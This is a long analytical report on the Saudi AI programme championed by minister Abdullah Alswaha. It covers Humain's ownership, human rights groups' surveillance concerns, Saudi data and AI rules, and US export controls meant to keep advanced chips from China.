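# Criticisms of the Saudi AI programme championed by Abdullah Alswaha

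## Who Alswaha is and what Saudi Arabia says it is building

Saudi Arabia is trying to become one of the world's main suppliers of compute, the processing power that companies need to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It plans to build large data centres in the kingdom, fill them with advanced, mostly American-designed chips, and sell access to them at home and abroad. The plan is part of Vision 2030, the state programme led by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman to make the economy less dependent on oil. Abdullah Alswaha, the Minister of Communications and Information Technology, presents the plan to foreign investors, technology companies and universities.

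### From Cisco to the ministry

Alswaha, whose name also appears in English as Al-Swaha and al-Sawahah, is an engineer. His official ministry biography, *Minister of Communications & Information Technology*, lists degrees in electrical engineering from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals and in computer science from the University of Washington. According to Saudipedia's *Abdullah al-Sawahah*, he joined the Saudi arm of Cisco, the American network equipment maker, in 2005 and took charge of it in 2016. The entry also lists him as an adviser to several ministries, including Defence and Interior, between 2005 and 2010. He then became the kingdom's chief digital officer, whose brief included a national digital identity scheme, and in April 2017 he became minister of communications and information technology.

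He also chairs the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecoms and issues licences, the Digital Government Authority, and the Saudi Space Agency. He sits on the boards of Neom, the new city in the north-west; Alat, an electronics manufacturer; and Humain, the state-owned company building much of the AI programme. The Humain seat matters for the rest of this report because it makes him more than a spokesman for the company, though it falls well short of giving him control.

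### The case he makes abroad

The core of Alswaha's argument is an analogy with oil. On a panel in the Saudi House pavilion at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that energy had been central to the twentieth century, that computing power and AI were defining the twenty-first, and that the energy gap of the past had become a computing gap. On this reasoning, a country that filled the first gap is well placed to fill the second. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia a Trusted Global Partner in Building the AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the four assets he named as energy, capital, infrastructure and human capabilities. It also calls the kingdom the world's largest energy provider. That description fits its crude oil exports better than its total energy output, which is lower than that of China or the United States.

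Alswaha made an earlier version of this case at Stanford University early in 2025. He emphasised attracting investment, training Saudis and using technology to diversify the economy, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Highlights Saudi Arabia's AI Ambitions, Vision 2030 at Stanford Lecture* (2025). A year later he was offering foreign companies a base from which to sell to the world. On the Riyadh stop of Microsoft's AI Tour in February 2026, he said that leading in AI takes computing, capital and customers, and that the kingdom supplies all three. According to MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026), the kingdom aims to close the computing gap with reliable energy for data centres, an "algorithmic gap" with Arabic language models for more than 400 million speakers, and a data gap with closer integration between training and deployment.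 The ministry does not explain what this integration would involve.

Alswaha supports the case with growth figures, saying in Riyadh that data centre capacity had risen from under 80 megawatts (MW) to more than 440, and the number of technology professionals from 150,000 to more than 406,000. MCIT's *Annual Report* (2026) gives nearly the same numbers for the end of 2025, 440.3 MW and 411,000 jobs. By August 2026 the jobs figure in his speeches had reached 450,000, according to Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026* (2026). These jobs figures cover the whole communications and IT sector. The ministry puts employment in data and AI at a little over 17,000, which is a more useful number for judging whether Saudis can staff an AI industry.

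The money figures vary even more. On a panel in February, Alswaha valued the digital economy at nearly $140 billion. The annual report gives 745.9 billion riyals (about $199 billion) for the digital economy and 199 billion riyals (about $53 billion) for the communications and information technology market. The ministry uses core, narrow and broad definitions of the digital economy, which may explain the differences, but its account of the panel gives no definition for his figure.

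Alswaha's best-known phrase describes the kingdom as a "trusted global partner". In the ministry's account of Davos, that standing comes from the four assets. These give companies reasons to build in Saudi Arabia, but they do not bear on what a foreign government or a Saudi citizen would want to be able to trust, such as who gets to use the chips and what the state does with people's data. The strategic agreement on AI that the kingdom signed with the United States in 2025, which he cites in his foreword to the annual report, is better evidence because it shows that Washington, at least, was willing to sign.

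On 31 August 2026, Alswaha opened LEAP, a Riyadh technology fair that his ministry lists among its own events. The claim that Saudi Arabia puts people first comes from the headline of Arab News' *Communications minister* (2026), which covered the event, and may be a summary of his message rather than a quotation. MCIT reports him making a similar point, that technology and national talent, especially young people, are driving the kingdom's progress. He also told the audience that the days of five- and ten-year technology plans were over because the pace of change demands faster and more flexible work. This is slightly at odds with a programme whose main targets fall in 2030.

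Ten days later he was in California. *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reports that on 9 September he met leaders from OpenAI, Dell, the coding-agent company Cognition AI and several investment firms. On 11 September he described an "integrated model" for attracting AI companies and helping them expand. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) links that speech to a plan for more than 14 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity, over thirty times what the country had at the end of 2025. He had made a different pitch in July, at the fair's new Asian edition in Hong Kong. According to MCIT, he described the East as a $34 trillion economy with 3.7 billion people that was building the foundations of the technology's future.

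Nearly all of these accounts come from his own ministry or from Saudi media. They are reliable evidence of what he wants foreign audiences to hear, but judging how far the programme has progressed requires other sources.

### Who does what

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) leads Saudi AI policy, not Alswaha. It is a separate state body with its own president, Abdullah Alghamdi. King Saud University lists both men on its board, each under his own office. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund, provides most of the money, and Humain does the building.

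| Body | Function | Leadership | Alswaha's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIT | Supervises and develops the communications and IT sector | Alswaha | Minister |
| CST | Regulates the sector and issues licences | Alswaha | Chairman |
| SDAIA | Data and AI policy | Abdullah Alghamdi, president | None in his official biography |
| PIF | Invests state wealth; majority owner of Humain | The crown prince, chairman | None in his official biography |
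| Humain | Builds data centres, models and applications | The crown prince, chairman; Tareq Amin, chief executive | Board member |

PIF launched Humain in May 2025, the week President Trump visited the kingdom. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) is in a US government file of material from foreign agents, with a covering note offering the announcement to someone preparing for the trip. The new company was to work on every stage of AI, from data centres and cloud services to models and finished applications. Arab News' *Saudi crown prince launches HUMAIN to position Kingdom as global AI hub* (2025) linked the company to Vision 2030 and singled out its development of Arabic language models.

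In October 2025 PIF and Aramco (2025) announced that Aramco, the national oil company, would buy a "significant minority stake" in Humain and that the two owners would combine their AI programmes in it. They announced the closing of the deal on 1 November 2026, according to the joint statement cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Under the deal, Aramco holds 49 per cent through a wholly owned subsidiary and PIF keeps 51 per cent, as confirmed by the text of the statement reprinted in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. Humain plans to have 3 GW of data centres by 2030. The Saudi state controls both Aramco and PIF, so Humain remains a state company, and the head of government still chairs it.

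### What Alswaha controls

Suppose a critic persuaded Alswaha that some part of the programme was a mistake. What could he change?

Alswaha could change a fair amount about the conditions for building. His ministry, MCIT, describes itself as the supervisor and "enabler" of the digital sector. Its annual report says that it and the rest of the government offer companies that build data centres help with procedures, faster permits and licences, more than 350,000 square metres of land, and four technology zones set aside for investors. The ministry also reports grants for technology companies through its National Technology Development Program. Alswaha chairs the CST, which issues licences in the sector. The ministry also encourages foreign manufacturers to produce in the kingdom. The agreements it reports for 2025 include two for making security cameras, one with Germany's Bosch and one with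 China's Kedacom, and one for making servers with China's Inspur. Critics of surveillance and critics of Chinese involvement would both have questions about these agreements.

He has much less authority over the rest. PIF and Aramco decide what money goes into Humain, and SDAIA is responsible for data and AI policy. The US government decides whether to license exports of advanced chips. His biography lists no authority over the police or the security services. He has one seat on Humain's board, whose chairman is also the prime minister he serves under. He can go to Davos and California to promote the company's data centres, but he cannot order the company to build them.

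The agreement between MCIT and Humain fits this picture. MCIT (2026) published its account on 1 September, the day after LEAP opened. Bassam Albassam, who heads the ministry's office for cloud computing and AI enablement, signed for the government, and Tareq Amin signed for Humain. They agreed to look for partnerships and investment, prepare specialised studies, exchange expertise and train Saudis together with Humain's academy. Most practically, they agreed to coordinate with other government bodies so that data centre projects can go ahead and expand. The ministry's account includes no sum of money, number of chips or commitment to buy anything. The Insurance Authority (2026), which supervises Saudi insurers, also signed a cooperation agreement with Humain on 31 August.

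Under the agreement, Humain and the ministry are to develop solutions for "the requirements of government entities", which makes the Saudi state a prospective user of Humain's products as well as the company's owner. Alswaha has roles on both sides of the agreement. His ministry supervises the sector, he chairs the sector's regulator, and he is a director of Humain. An outside investor would want to know how he keeps these roles apart, but the ministry does not explain this in its account.

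Under Vision 2030, the government also assesses its own work. MCIT reports that it completed its strategy for the sector with a performance rate of 89 per cent, and that the Council of Economic and Development Affairs approved the assessment of the strategy's impact. Saudipedia lists Alswaha as a member of that council. The result may well be fair, but like most of the official figures on the programme, it is the government's assessment of itself.

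### Whom the critics address

Most critics of the programme address the Saudi state, PIF or Humain. Alswaha decides little of the programme alone, so it would be unfair to read their criticism as an attack on him unless they name him. He is, however, responsible for the case he makes in public and for what his ministry and the regulator do, and he shares responsibility for Humain with its other directors.

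The serious objections are about the programme, but Conference Intel's *Saudi Arabia's National AI Strategy*, a short notice of Alswaha's Stanford talk, judges him by name. It credits him with real fluency on the hardware problems that hold AI back, such as the waste in moving data between memory and processor and the cost of the fast memory that AI chips need. But it criticises him for offering no engineering substance behind his examples, and calls the talk "a sovereign wealth pitch with slides". The notice is labelled "AI review", which suggests that software wrote it, so it should not count as expert opinion.

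Human rights groups argue that the programme will make it easier for a repressive state to watch its people and punish dissent. US security analysts and senators fear that American technology will reach China through the kingdom, either as re-exported chips or as computing power that Chinese customers use over the internet. Financial and industry observers doubt that Saudi Arabia can pay for the data centres, power them and find enough customers to fill them.

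## Human rights groups on surveillance and repression

Human rights groups have documented for years how Saudi Arabia jails people for what they write online. More recently, they have objected that AI will help the state find more of these people. Across their reports, they argue that the state collects data from cameras, digital services and social media, and that AI then identifies people in the footage and sorts what they write. They argue that prosecutors use the results to bring charges under counterterrorism and cybercrime laws vague enough to cover most criticism, and that no independent court, newspaper or regulator can check the process.

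There is strong evidence of the prosecutions and the lack of checks, and reasonable evidence of data collection. There is little evidence that AI is used to pick out dissidents, the step where Humain would matter most.

### Prosecutions for online speech

Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, supported women's rights on social media and posted photographs of herself without an abaya, the traditional robe. The authorities arrested her in November 2022, and a court later sentenced her to 11 years in prison. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025* reports that an appeals court cut the sentence to five years in August 2025 and added a five-year travel ban. She will stay in prison until late 2027, according to *Still Not Free* (2026), the annual report of ALQST, a rights group founded by the Saudi activist Yahya Assiri.

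Saudi authorities arrested Ahmed al-Doush, a British business analyst at Bank of America, at Riyadh airport in August 2024 as he was returning home from a family visit. A court sentenced him to ten years. Civicus Monitor's *Saudi Arabia Cracks Down on Online Critics* (2026) reports that judges have since reduced this to eight years and then, in April 2026, to five, and that a UN working group found his detention arbitrary. Amnesty adds that his interrogators focused on his posts and an alleged link to a Saudi critic in exile, and that the authorities withheld even the charges from his family and British consular officials. The posts were years old, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Saudi Arabia* (2026). Their age matters to the argument about AI because software can search years of old posts much faster than an investigator can.

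Amnesty and Human Rights Watch do not attribute either arrest to AI, but the cases show how the state responds to posts it finds.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 44 prisoner releases between December 2024 and February 2025, including that of Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student who had served four years of a 27-year sentence for tweets. ALQST welcomes the releases but doubts that they reflect a change of policy. Most of those freed are still under travel bans or other restrictions. In October 2025, a court sentenced the veteran activist Mohammed al-Bejadi to another 25 years.

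The laws behind these cases are broad. ALQST explains that even a non-violent act can count as terrorism if it involves "disturbing public order". Anyone who portrays the king or crown prince, even indirectly, in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute faces five to ten years in prison. Under Article 6 of the Anti-Cybercrime Law, a person who produces, sends or stores material that harms public order, religious values or public morals can get up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 3 million riyals ($800,000). The kingdom also has no criminal code, so judges have wide discretion over what counts as a crime and how to punish it.

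Laws this vague would also make an AI system's mistakes hard to catch. To prove that software had wrongly flagged a post, a defendant would need to know clearly what counts as a lawful post and have a court willing to listen. ALQST reports that the authorities have routinely held trials in secret since October 2018, that prosecutors can hold terrorism suspects without outside contact for up to 90 days, and that independent observers may not monitor the prisons or courts.

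Criticising the AI programme is risky for Saudis. Asaad al-Ghamdi, a teacher, was initially sentenced to 20 years in prison for posts attacking government policies, including Vision 2030, and served two. In May 2026 the media regulator questioned 49 citizens over 68 alleged social media violations, after Saudis had complained online that state-owned companies were hiring underqualified foreigners. After cases like these, a Saudi engineer who doubts the AI programme or Humain has good reason to keep quiet, so silence at home is poor evidence of public support.

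Critics abroad can speak more freely, but they have trouble reaching Saudis. Civicus Monitor reports that since 30 April 2026 Meta has blocked access inside the kingdom to the Facebook accounts of ALQST, Assiri and others at the government's request. The government asked X for similar blocks, but X had not complied as of 20 May.

### What the state can already see

The state can collect data without Humain. About 99 per cent of people aged 15 to 74 used the internet in 2025 and about 98 per cent used online government services, according to *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) by DGA Group, an advisory firm that works for companies in the kingdom. Most of the resulting records are routine and administrative, as in any country with good digital services. The rights groups worry about how the security services could use them.

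LEAP Forward's *Big Vision, Bold Moves*, an article in the LEAP fair's magazine, describes a Saudi national platform called Sawaher that uses AI to analyse video from more than 15,000 cameras and send alerts in real time. The article does not mention facial recognition or dissidents, or explain what triggers an alert. Dubai's police planned to have 300,000 cameras in their Oyoon programme by 2023 and use facial recognition with them, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation. Sawaher looks small by comparison, though the kingdom may well have cameras outside the platform. Alswaha's connection to camera surveillance is through his ministry's camera-making agreements with Bosch and Kedacom.

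The reported use of spyware is more serious because it targeted particular critics. SMEX reports that the phone of the women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul was infected with Pegasus, spyware sold by the Israeli company NSO Group, shortly before her arrest. It also reports that Pegasus was used to monitor the fiancée and associates of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before and after Saudi agents murdered him in 2018. SMEX based these accounts on published reporting and did no forensic work of its own. An earlier Human Rights Watch investigation, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human Rights Watch highlights role of surveillance technology*, also describes the hacking of critics' accounts.

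A security service that uses spyware has to decide whose phones to attack, and it has a limited number of analysts to make that choice. AI could remove this limit, because a language model that could read millions of posts and rank the people who wrote them by hostility to the government would do much of the analysts' work. This is the most worrying version of the rights groups' argument, and it depends more on AI's ability to analyse text than on facial recognition.

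### What Humain would add

Americans for Democracy and Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB) responded to the 2025 deal under which Nvidia would supply Humain with 18,000 advanced chips in *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia*. ADHRB argues that the Saudi authorities already spy on dissidents with other tools, and that more experience with AI would help them identify people from camera footage and social media posts. It concludes that the kingdom should not get the chips at all.

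The premise about past behaviour is sound, but the conclusion is harder to defend. Facial recognition does not require thousands of the newest chips, and LEAP Forward reports that SDAIA has acquired more than 500 Nvidia H100s of its own. Keeping chips from Humain would not stop the Saudi police from using facial recognition. It might limit the mass analysis of text and video, which takes far more compute, but ADHRB does not make that argument.

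The Gulf Centre for Human Rights is more concerned with the models. Its *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) points out that a chatbot influences what people can find out and how they understand current events, and that the same technology can produce smear campaigns. It predicts that, without human rights checks and clear safeguards, investment in Humain "will further restrict the online civic space". Its evidence doesn't support that much certainty, since the paper gives no example of a Humain model refusing a political question or smearing anyone.

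SMEX also makes a good case for Arabic models. Foreign platforms handle Arabic dialects badly and wrongly remove lawful political speech, so models trained in the region could help people speak more freely. But a model that can understand a Saudi patient describing symptoms in dialect could also be used to detect Saudi jokes about the crown prince. Whether better Arabic AI helps or harms Saudis depends heavily on who runs it and what they are allowed to do with it.

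The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, raised a related worry in 2026 about Humain's partnership with Mistral, the French AI company. The two plan to expand infrastructure, build models tailored to the region and supply regulated industries. They call their aim "sovereign AI", meaning that Saudi organisations would keep control of their data, models and computers. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights* asks whether this could also strengthen surveillance and censorship, a fair question that it does not answer. Mistral is known for open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, so Humain could have used those without a partnership. The partnership adds engineering help and custom models, and the important details are what those models will do and for whom.

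Human Rights Watch's criticism concerns PIF, Humain's majority owner. Its report *The Man Who Bought The World* cites Saudi government documents, filed in a Canadian court, which indicate that in 2017 an adviser to the crown prince ordered the transfer to PIF of 20 companies captured during an "anti-corruption" campaign. One of them owned the two planes that Khashoggi's killers later used to fly to Istanbul. The transfers did not involve AI, but another episode in the report is directly relevant to Humain. In 2020 PIF's board voted against buying shares during the market crash. The crown prince, who chairs the fund, then obtained a decree from the king setting aside the fund's rules, as PIF's governor recounted on television. The crown prince also chairs Humain, so an internal Humain policy against helping the security services would depend on his willingness to keep it.

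Human Rights Watch wants companies to investigate the human rights risks before they deal with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), and to suspend the relationship if they cannot avoid serious harm. That advice would cover Google, which announced an AI hub near Dammam with the fund in October 2024. In LEAP Forward, Google's regional head, Anthony Nakache, talks about the hub's benefits for growth, jobs and Arabic AI. *The High Cost of Change*, an earlier Human Rights Watch report, asked technology companies to stop selling surveillance tools to the kingdom and to investigate whether past sales had helped it spy on dissidents.

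ADHRB, the Gulf Centre and HRF cite no case in which the Saudi state used a Humain system against a dissident. They make predictions about the state and the company, and none of them names Alswaha. The nearest thing to evidence of official use is DGA Group's report that the Ministry of Commerce has adopted a cluster of Nvidia chips from Humain. This confirms that ministries are becoming customers, but it does not show that security services are. Saudi Arabia has secret trials and no independent monitors, so outsiders might not learn of abuse for years, and the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

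### What the rules cover

ADHRB also argues that Saudi Arabia has no law or regulation limiting the use of AI, only unenforceable guidelines. That was too strong even in 2025, because the Personal Data Protection Law applies to AI systems that process personal data, and CMS, an international law firm, dates its full enforcement to September 2024. ADHRB was right that no law deals specifically with AI. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still found no such law and no formal plan to pass one.

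| Instrument | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Fully enforced since September 2024 | Yes; SDAIA enforces it |
| AI Ethics Principles | Issued by SDAIA | No |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2026 | No |
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft put to consultation in spring 2026 | Unclear |
| AI-First Policy | Draft; consultation closed in July 2026 | Unclear |

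Fines under the data protection law run up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) and can double for a repeat offence, according to Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. They found little public information about fines that SDAIA had imposed. Legal 500, a guide to the legal profession, describes enforcement as becoming more active and structured.

The kingdom now regulates companies that mishandle customer data, but the rights groups are mainly worried about the state. The law restricts the state much less, and it leaves the most room to the agencies most likely to misuse AI against critics. Article 6 lets a public body process personal data without consent when security or a court requires it. The law also leaves the powers of the National Cybersecurity Authority intact, and Al Tamimi & Company's *An overview of Saudi Arabia's amended Personal Data Protection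 Law* finds it unclear how far that reservation extends. Mondaq's *THE DIGITAL ECONOMY POLICY AND SDAIA'S ROLE* explains that the Interior Ministry and the security agencies investigate offences under the cybercrime law.

The choice of regulator makes this worse. SDAIA enforces the data protection law and writes the AI guidelines. According to DGA Group, it also oversees the National Information Center, which runs national data infrastructure, and the National Center for AI, which develops and deploys AI. SDAIA would therefore have to investigate its own agencies, and it reports to the same government that prosecutes people for tweets.

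Latham & Watkins' *Artificial Intelligence Law* describes the ethics principles as not legally binding and identifies no powers that SDAIA has to enforce them specifically. The newer risk framework is more practical and applies to both public and private bodies. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* reports that the framework counts spying as a harmful use of AI. Organisations rate a harm's likelihood and impact on four-level scales, then multiply the two ratings to get a score of up to 16.

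The scoring is lenient. Loss of basic rights has the top impact score of 4. If a system has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of causing it in a given year, that is multiplied by a likelihood score of 3, and the result of 12 counts as "high". Only a chance of 50 per cent or more brings the score to 16, the "catastrophic" level. The organisation does the scoring itself and may accept a risk that falls within its agreed limits. The framework's worked example is a government office using a language model to draft internal reports, which is very different from a police force searching camera footage.

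The draft Responsible AI Policy covers government bodies as well as companies and individuals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). DGA Group lists a register of AI systems, risk tiers and audits among the policy's provisions. If SDAIA makes the policy binding and applies it to the Interior Ministry, ADHRB's complaint about unenforceable guidelines will be much weaker. An exemption for security agencies would leave the complaint largely intact.

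Alswaha's own regulator, the CST, describes its guide for technology companies adopting AI, *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* (2026), as advisory and non-binding.

Foreign customers may get better protection than Saudis. In April 2025 the government began consulting on a draft law that would let foreign entities keep data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws, in facilities called "data embassies". This would address foreign governments' concerns about which law applies to data held in Saudi data centres, but it would not help Saudis whose data stays under Saudi law. CMS reports that the draft has not been enacted.

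### The official reply

Saudi officials often talk about AI ethics, and some of their statements are close to the critics' view. At a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, warned of the risks of handing important decisions to AI systems without enough oversight. Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026) reports that he wanted governance to keep pace with innovation and preserve the human role. One of his advisers, Abdulrahman Al-Habib, told Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that humans are more dangerous than AI because they build the technology and decide how to use it. He added that the kingdom had developed more than 12 tools for governing AI.

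The rights groups would agree with Al-Habib about the humans, but they object to who is in charge and what those people have already done. The same objection applies to SDAIA's position that the developer and the operator are responsible when an AI system causes harm, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026). If the operator is the Interior Ministry, a Saudi with a complaint would have to take it to the courts that sentenced al-Otaibi and al-Doush.

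*Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* (Obaid, 2026) reports that Fares Al-Otaibi, the acting head of the Saudi mission to the UN, told the Security Council in November 2026 that human oversight must remain a fundamental principle in the use of AI. He also called for more openness about what AI systems can do and where they fail. The debate was about resolving conflicts, and the speech placed no obligations on anyone in Saudi Arabia. Human oversight would not settle the rights groups' complaint, because a person who reviews every AI alert can still send the wrong people to prison, and it was human judges who convicted the defendants al-Otaibi and al-Doush.

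Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. The forum promoted responsible AI through a Riyadh AI Declaration, which SMEX reports critics found hard to reconcile with the kingdom's record. At the same event, Human Rights Watch and ALQST held a workshop on the use of cybercrime laws against activists. After Saudi officials complained, UN staff took down the video and transcript, and later put up an edited version without the remarks about Saudi abuses. They justified the cuts by citing the forum's code of conduct, which discourages participants from singling out governments. According to Human Rights Watch, one of its researchers was also threatened with expulsion.

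## US security analysts on chips and China

American security analysts worry more about what China might get out of the programme than about what the Saudi police might do with AI. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China because they could help it build weapons and mount cyberattacks. Saudi Arabia wants the same chips, and it buys arms from China, trains with the Chinese navy and depends on Chinese companies for much of its telecoms network.

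### How China could benefit

The simplest route is diversion, the physical transfer of licensed chips to a user or country barred from having them. The closest precedent is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*, reports in 2022 alleged that the Emirati AI company G42 was passing advanced American chips to China, and Washington pressed it to sell its Chinese investments. A newer case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based chip firm that the United States is about to blacklist, according to Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026). In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) writes that reports put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

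None of the critics cites a confirmed diversion of chips from Saudi Arabia. This counts only slightly in the kingdom's favour, because Washington first approved a large sale to Humain in November 2025, so there have been few chips to divert and little time to detect any diversion.

Remote access is harder to police because a Chinese company can rent chips in Riyadh over the internet while the hardware stays where inspectors expect to find it. US law largely allowed this for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export.

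Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. One anonymous industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms outside China while the rules were unclear, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. The estimate does not include a figure for Saudi Arabia.

Technology can also leak through people and networks. Rumley (2025), of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, gives the fullest evidence about this risk in Saudi Arabia in *Unpacking the China File in U.S.-Saudi Relations*. Huawei and other Chinese firms supply much of the telecoms network, Alibaba has built cloud data centres, and two other Chinese companies have begun building large data centres in Riyadh and Jeddah. Rumley also cites a 2024 *New York Times* report that found dozens of students from Chinese military-linked universities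 at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), the centre of Saudi work on AI.

These ties show opportunity, but some matter more than others. Rumley includes the use of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek in data centres run by Aramco. This brings Chinese technology into the kingdom, but running the model does not by itself give Beijing access to American chips. Chinese networking equipment in a data centre full of Nvidia chips would be a much more direct risk. The risk from the students at KAUST falls somewhere in between and depends on which machines and research they can access.

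Saudi investment can also help Chinese AI companies. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the venture capital arm of Aramco, one of Humain's two owners, joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. Chip controls cannot stop such investment, so Washington would have to ask the Saudis to end it.

### The worry about losing the lead

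Some critics would object to the sales even if nothing reached China. They fear that development of the most capable AI models will move from the United States to wherever energy and capital are cheapest.

In a May 2025 letter, published in Senate Democrats' *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’*, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and six other Democrats warned that the Chinese military could use Saudi and Emirati data centres to train models that would threaten American troops. They also argued that the deals would encourage companies to build abroad and push American start-ups down the queue for scarce chips. They suggested that Trump himself benefited most, because Saudi and Emirati funds had bought his family's cryptocurrencies.

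The letter is weaker on Saudi Arabia than it looks because it treats Saudi Arabia and the UAE as one. The senators wrote of "millions" of chips, but much of that total came from the UAE's preliminary agreement for 500,000 a year. The first phase of the Saudi deal was for 18,000.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are*, any good, are more careful. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they accepted that good deals could protect American technology and win partners, and they set out what a good deal would need:

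- Companies that receive many chips should cut financial ties to China and remove Chinese technology from their systems.
- Large data centres should meet US government cybersecurity standards.
- Chinese customers should not be able to use the chips remotely for military or intelligence work, or to train advanced models.
- Companies should get US permission before moving chips elsewhere, and report regularly on where the chips are.

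The analysts did not want to ban Chinese customers altogether, because keeping them dependent on foreign cloud services has some benefits for Washington. They also preferred to split the chips among several companies, or to give American firms a stake in the data centres. Humain is close to the arrangement they liked least, a single state-backed company with a very large order.

The main means of enforcement is the threat to refuse future licences. AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer that cheats would soon fall behind. The threat is a good deterrent against a company that wants to stay in business for decades, but it would not recover a stolen model or chips already in China.

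### What Washington has allowed

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have allowed a foreign company that met strict security standards to buy computing power equal to 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2027. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it agreed to the first Saudi deal the same month.

After that deal, the chips still needed an export licence, which is US government permission to send a controlled product abroad. On 18 November 2025 Rumley noted that Washington had yet to give final approval. It did so the next day, while the crown prince was in the United States. The Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to Humain and G42, according to Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*. Neither Soliman nor Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI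 Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, makes clear whether each company can buy 35,000 or the two must share them, so the figure is best read as an upper limit for Humain. Hancock adds that on the same day Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

The UAE has since moved ahead. On 10 July 2026 BIS put it in Country Group A:5, a category with looser controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips. The rule itself, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for the UAE despite its A:5 status and exempts only its government and companies on an approved list. To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

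Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status as of September 2026. It is in Group D:4, so exporters need a licence to send it advanced chips. The company at the centre of the 2022 allegations therefore now has easier access to them than Humain, against which the critics cite no such allegation. BIS justified the UAE's easier access by citing the country's own export controls, the American control officer stationed there and its military help against Iran.

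Washington has also been closing loopholes in its export controls. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. A rule on remote access followed in November. Its stated aim, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

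Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November and applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Humain could serve a small Chinese customer without a licence, but renting a large cluster to Chinese companies would require one. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

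This comes close to the limit on remote use that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted, and in one respect goes further, because it applies, with some exceptions, whatever the customer is doing. Its weak point is the word "knows", since a Chinese company could rent through a front company. The rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, but BIS has to check the data centres, and American Security Project reports that the bureau lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025.

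The November rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to Saudi Arabia already needed a licence because it is in Group D:4, so its absence from the list does not imply a low risk of diversion.

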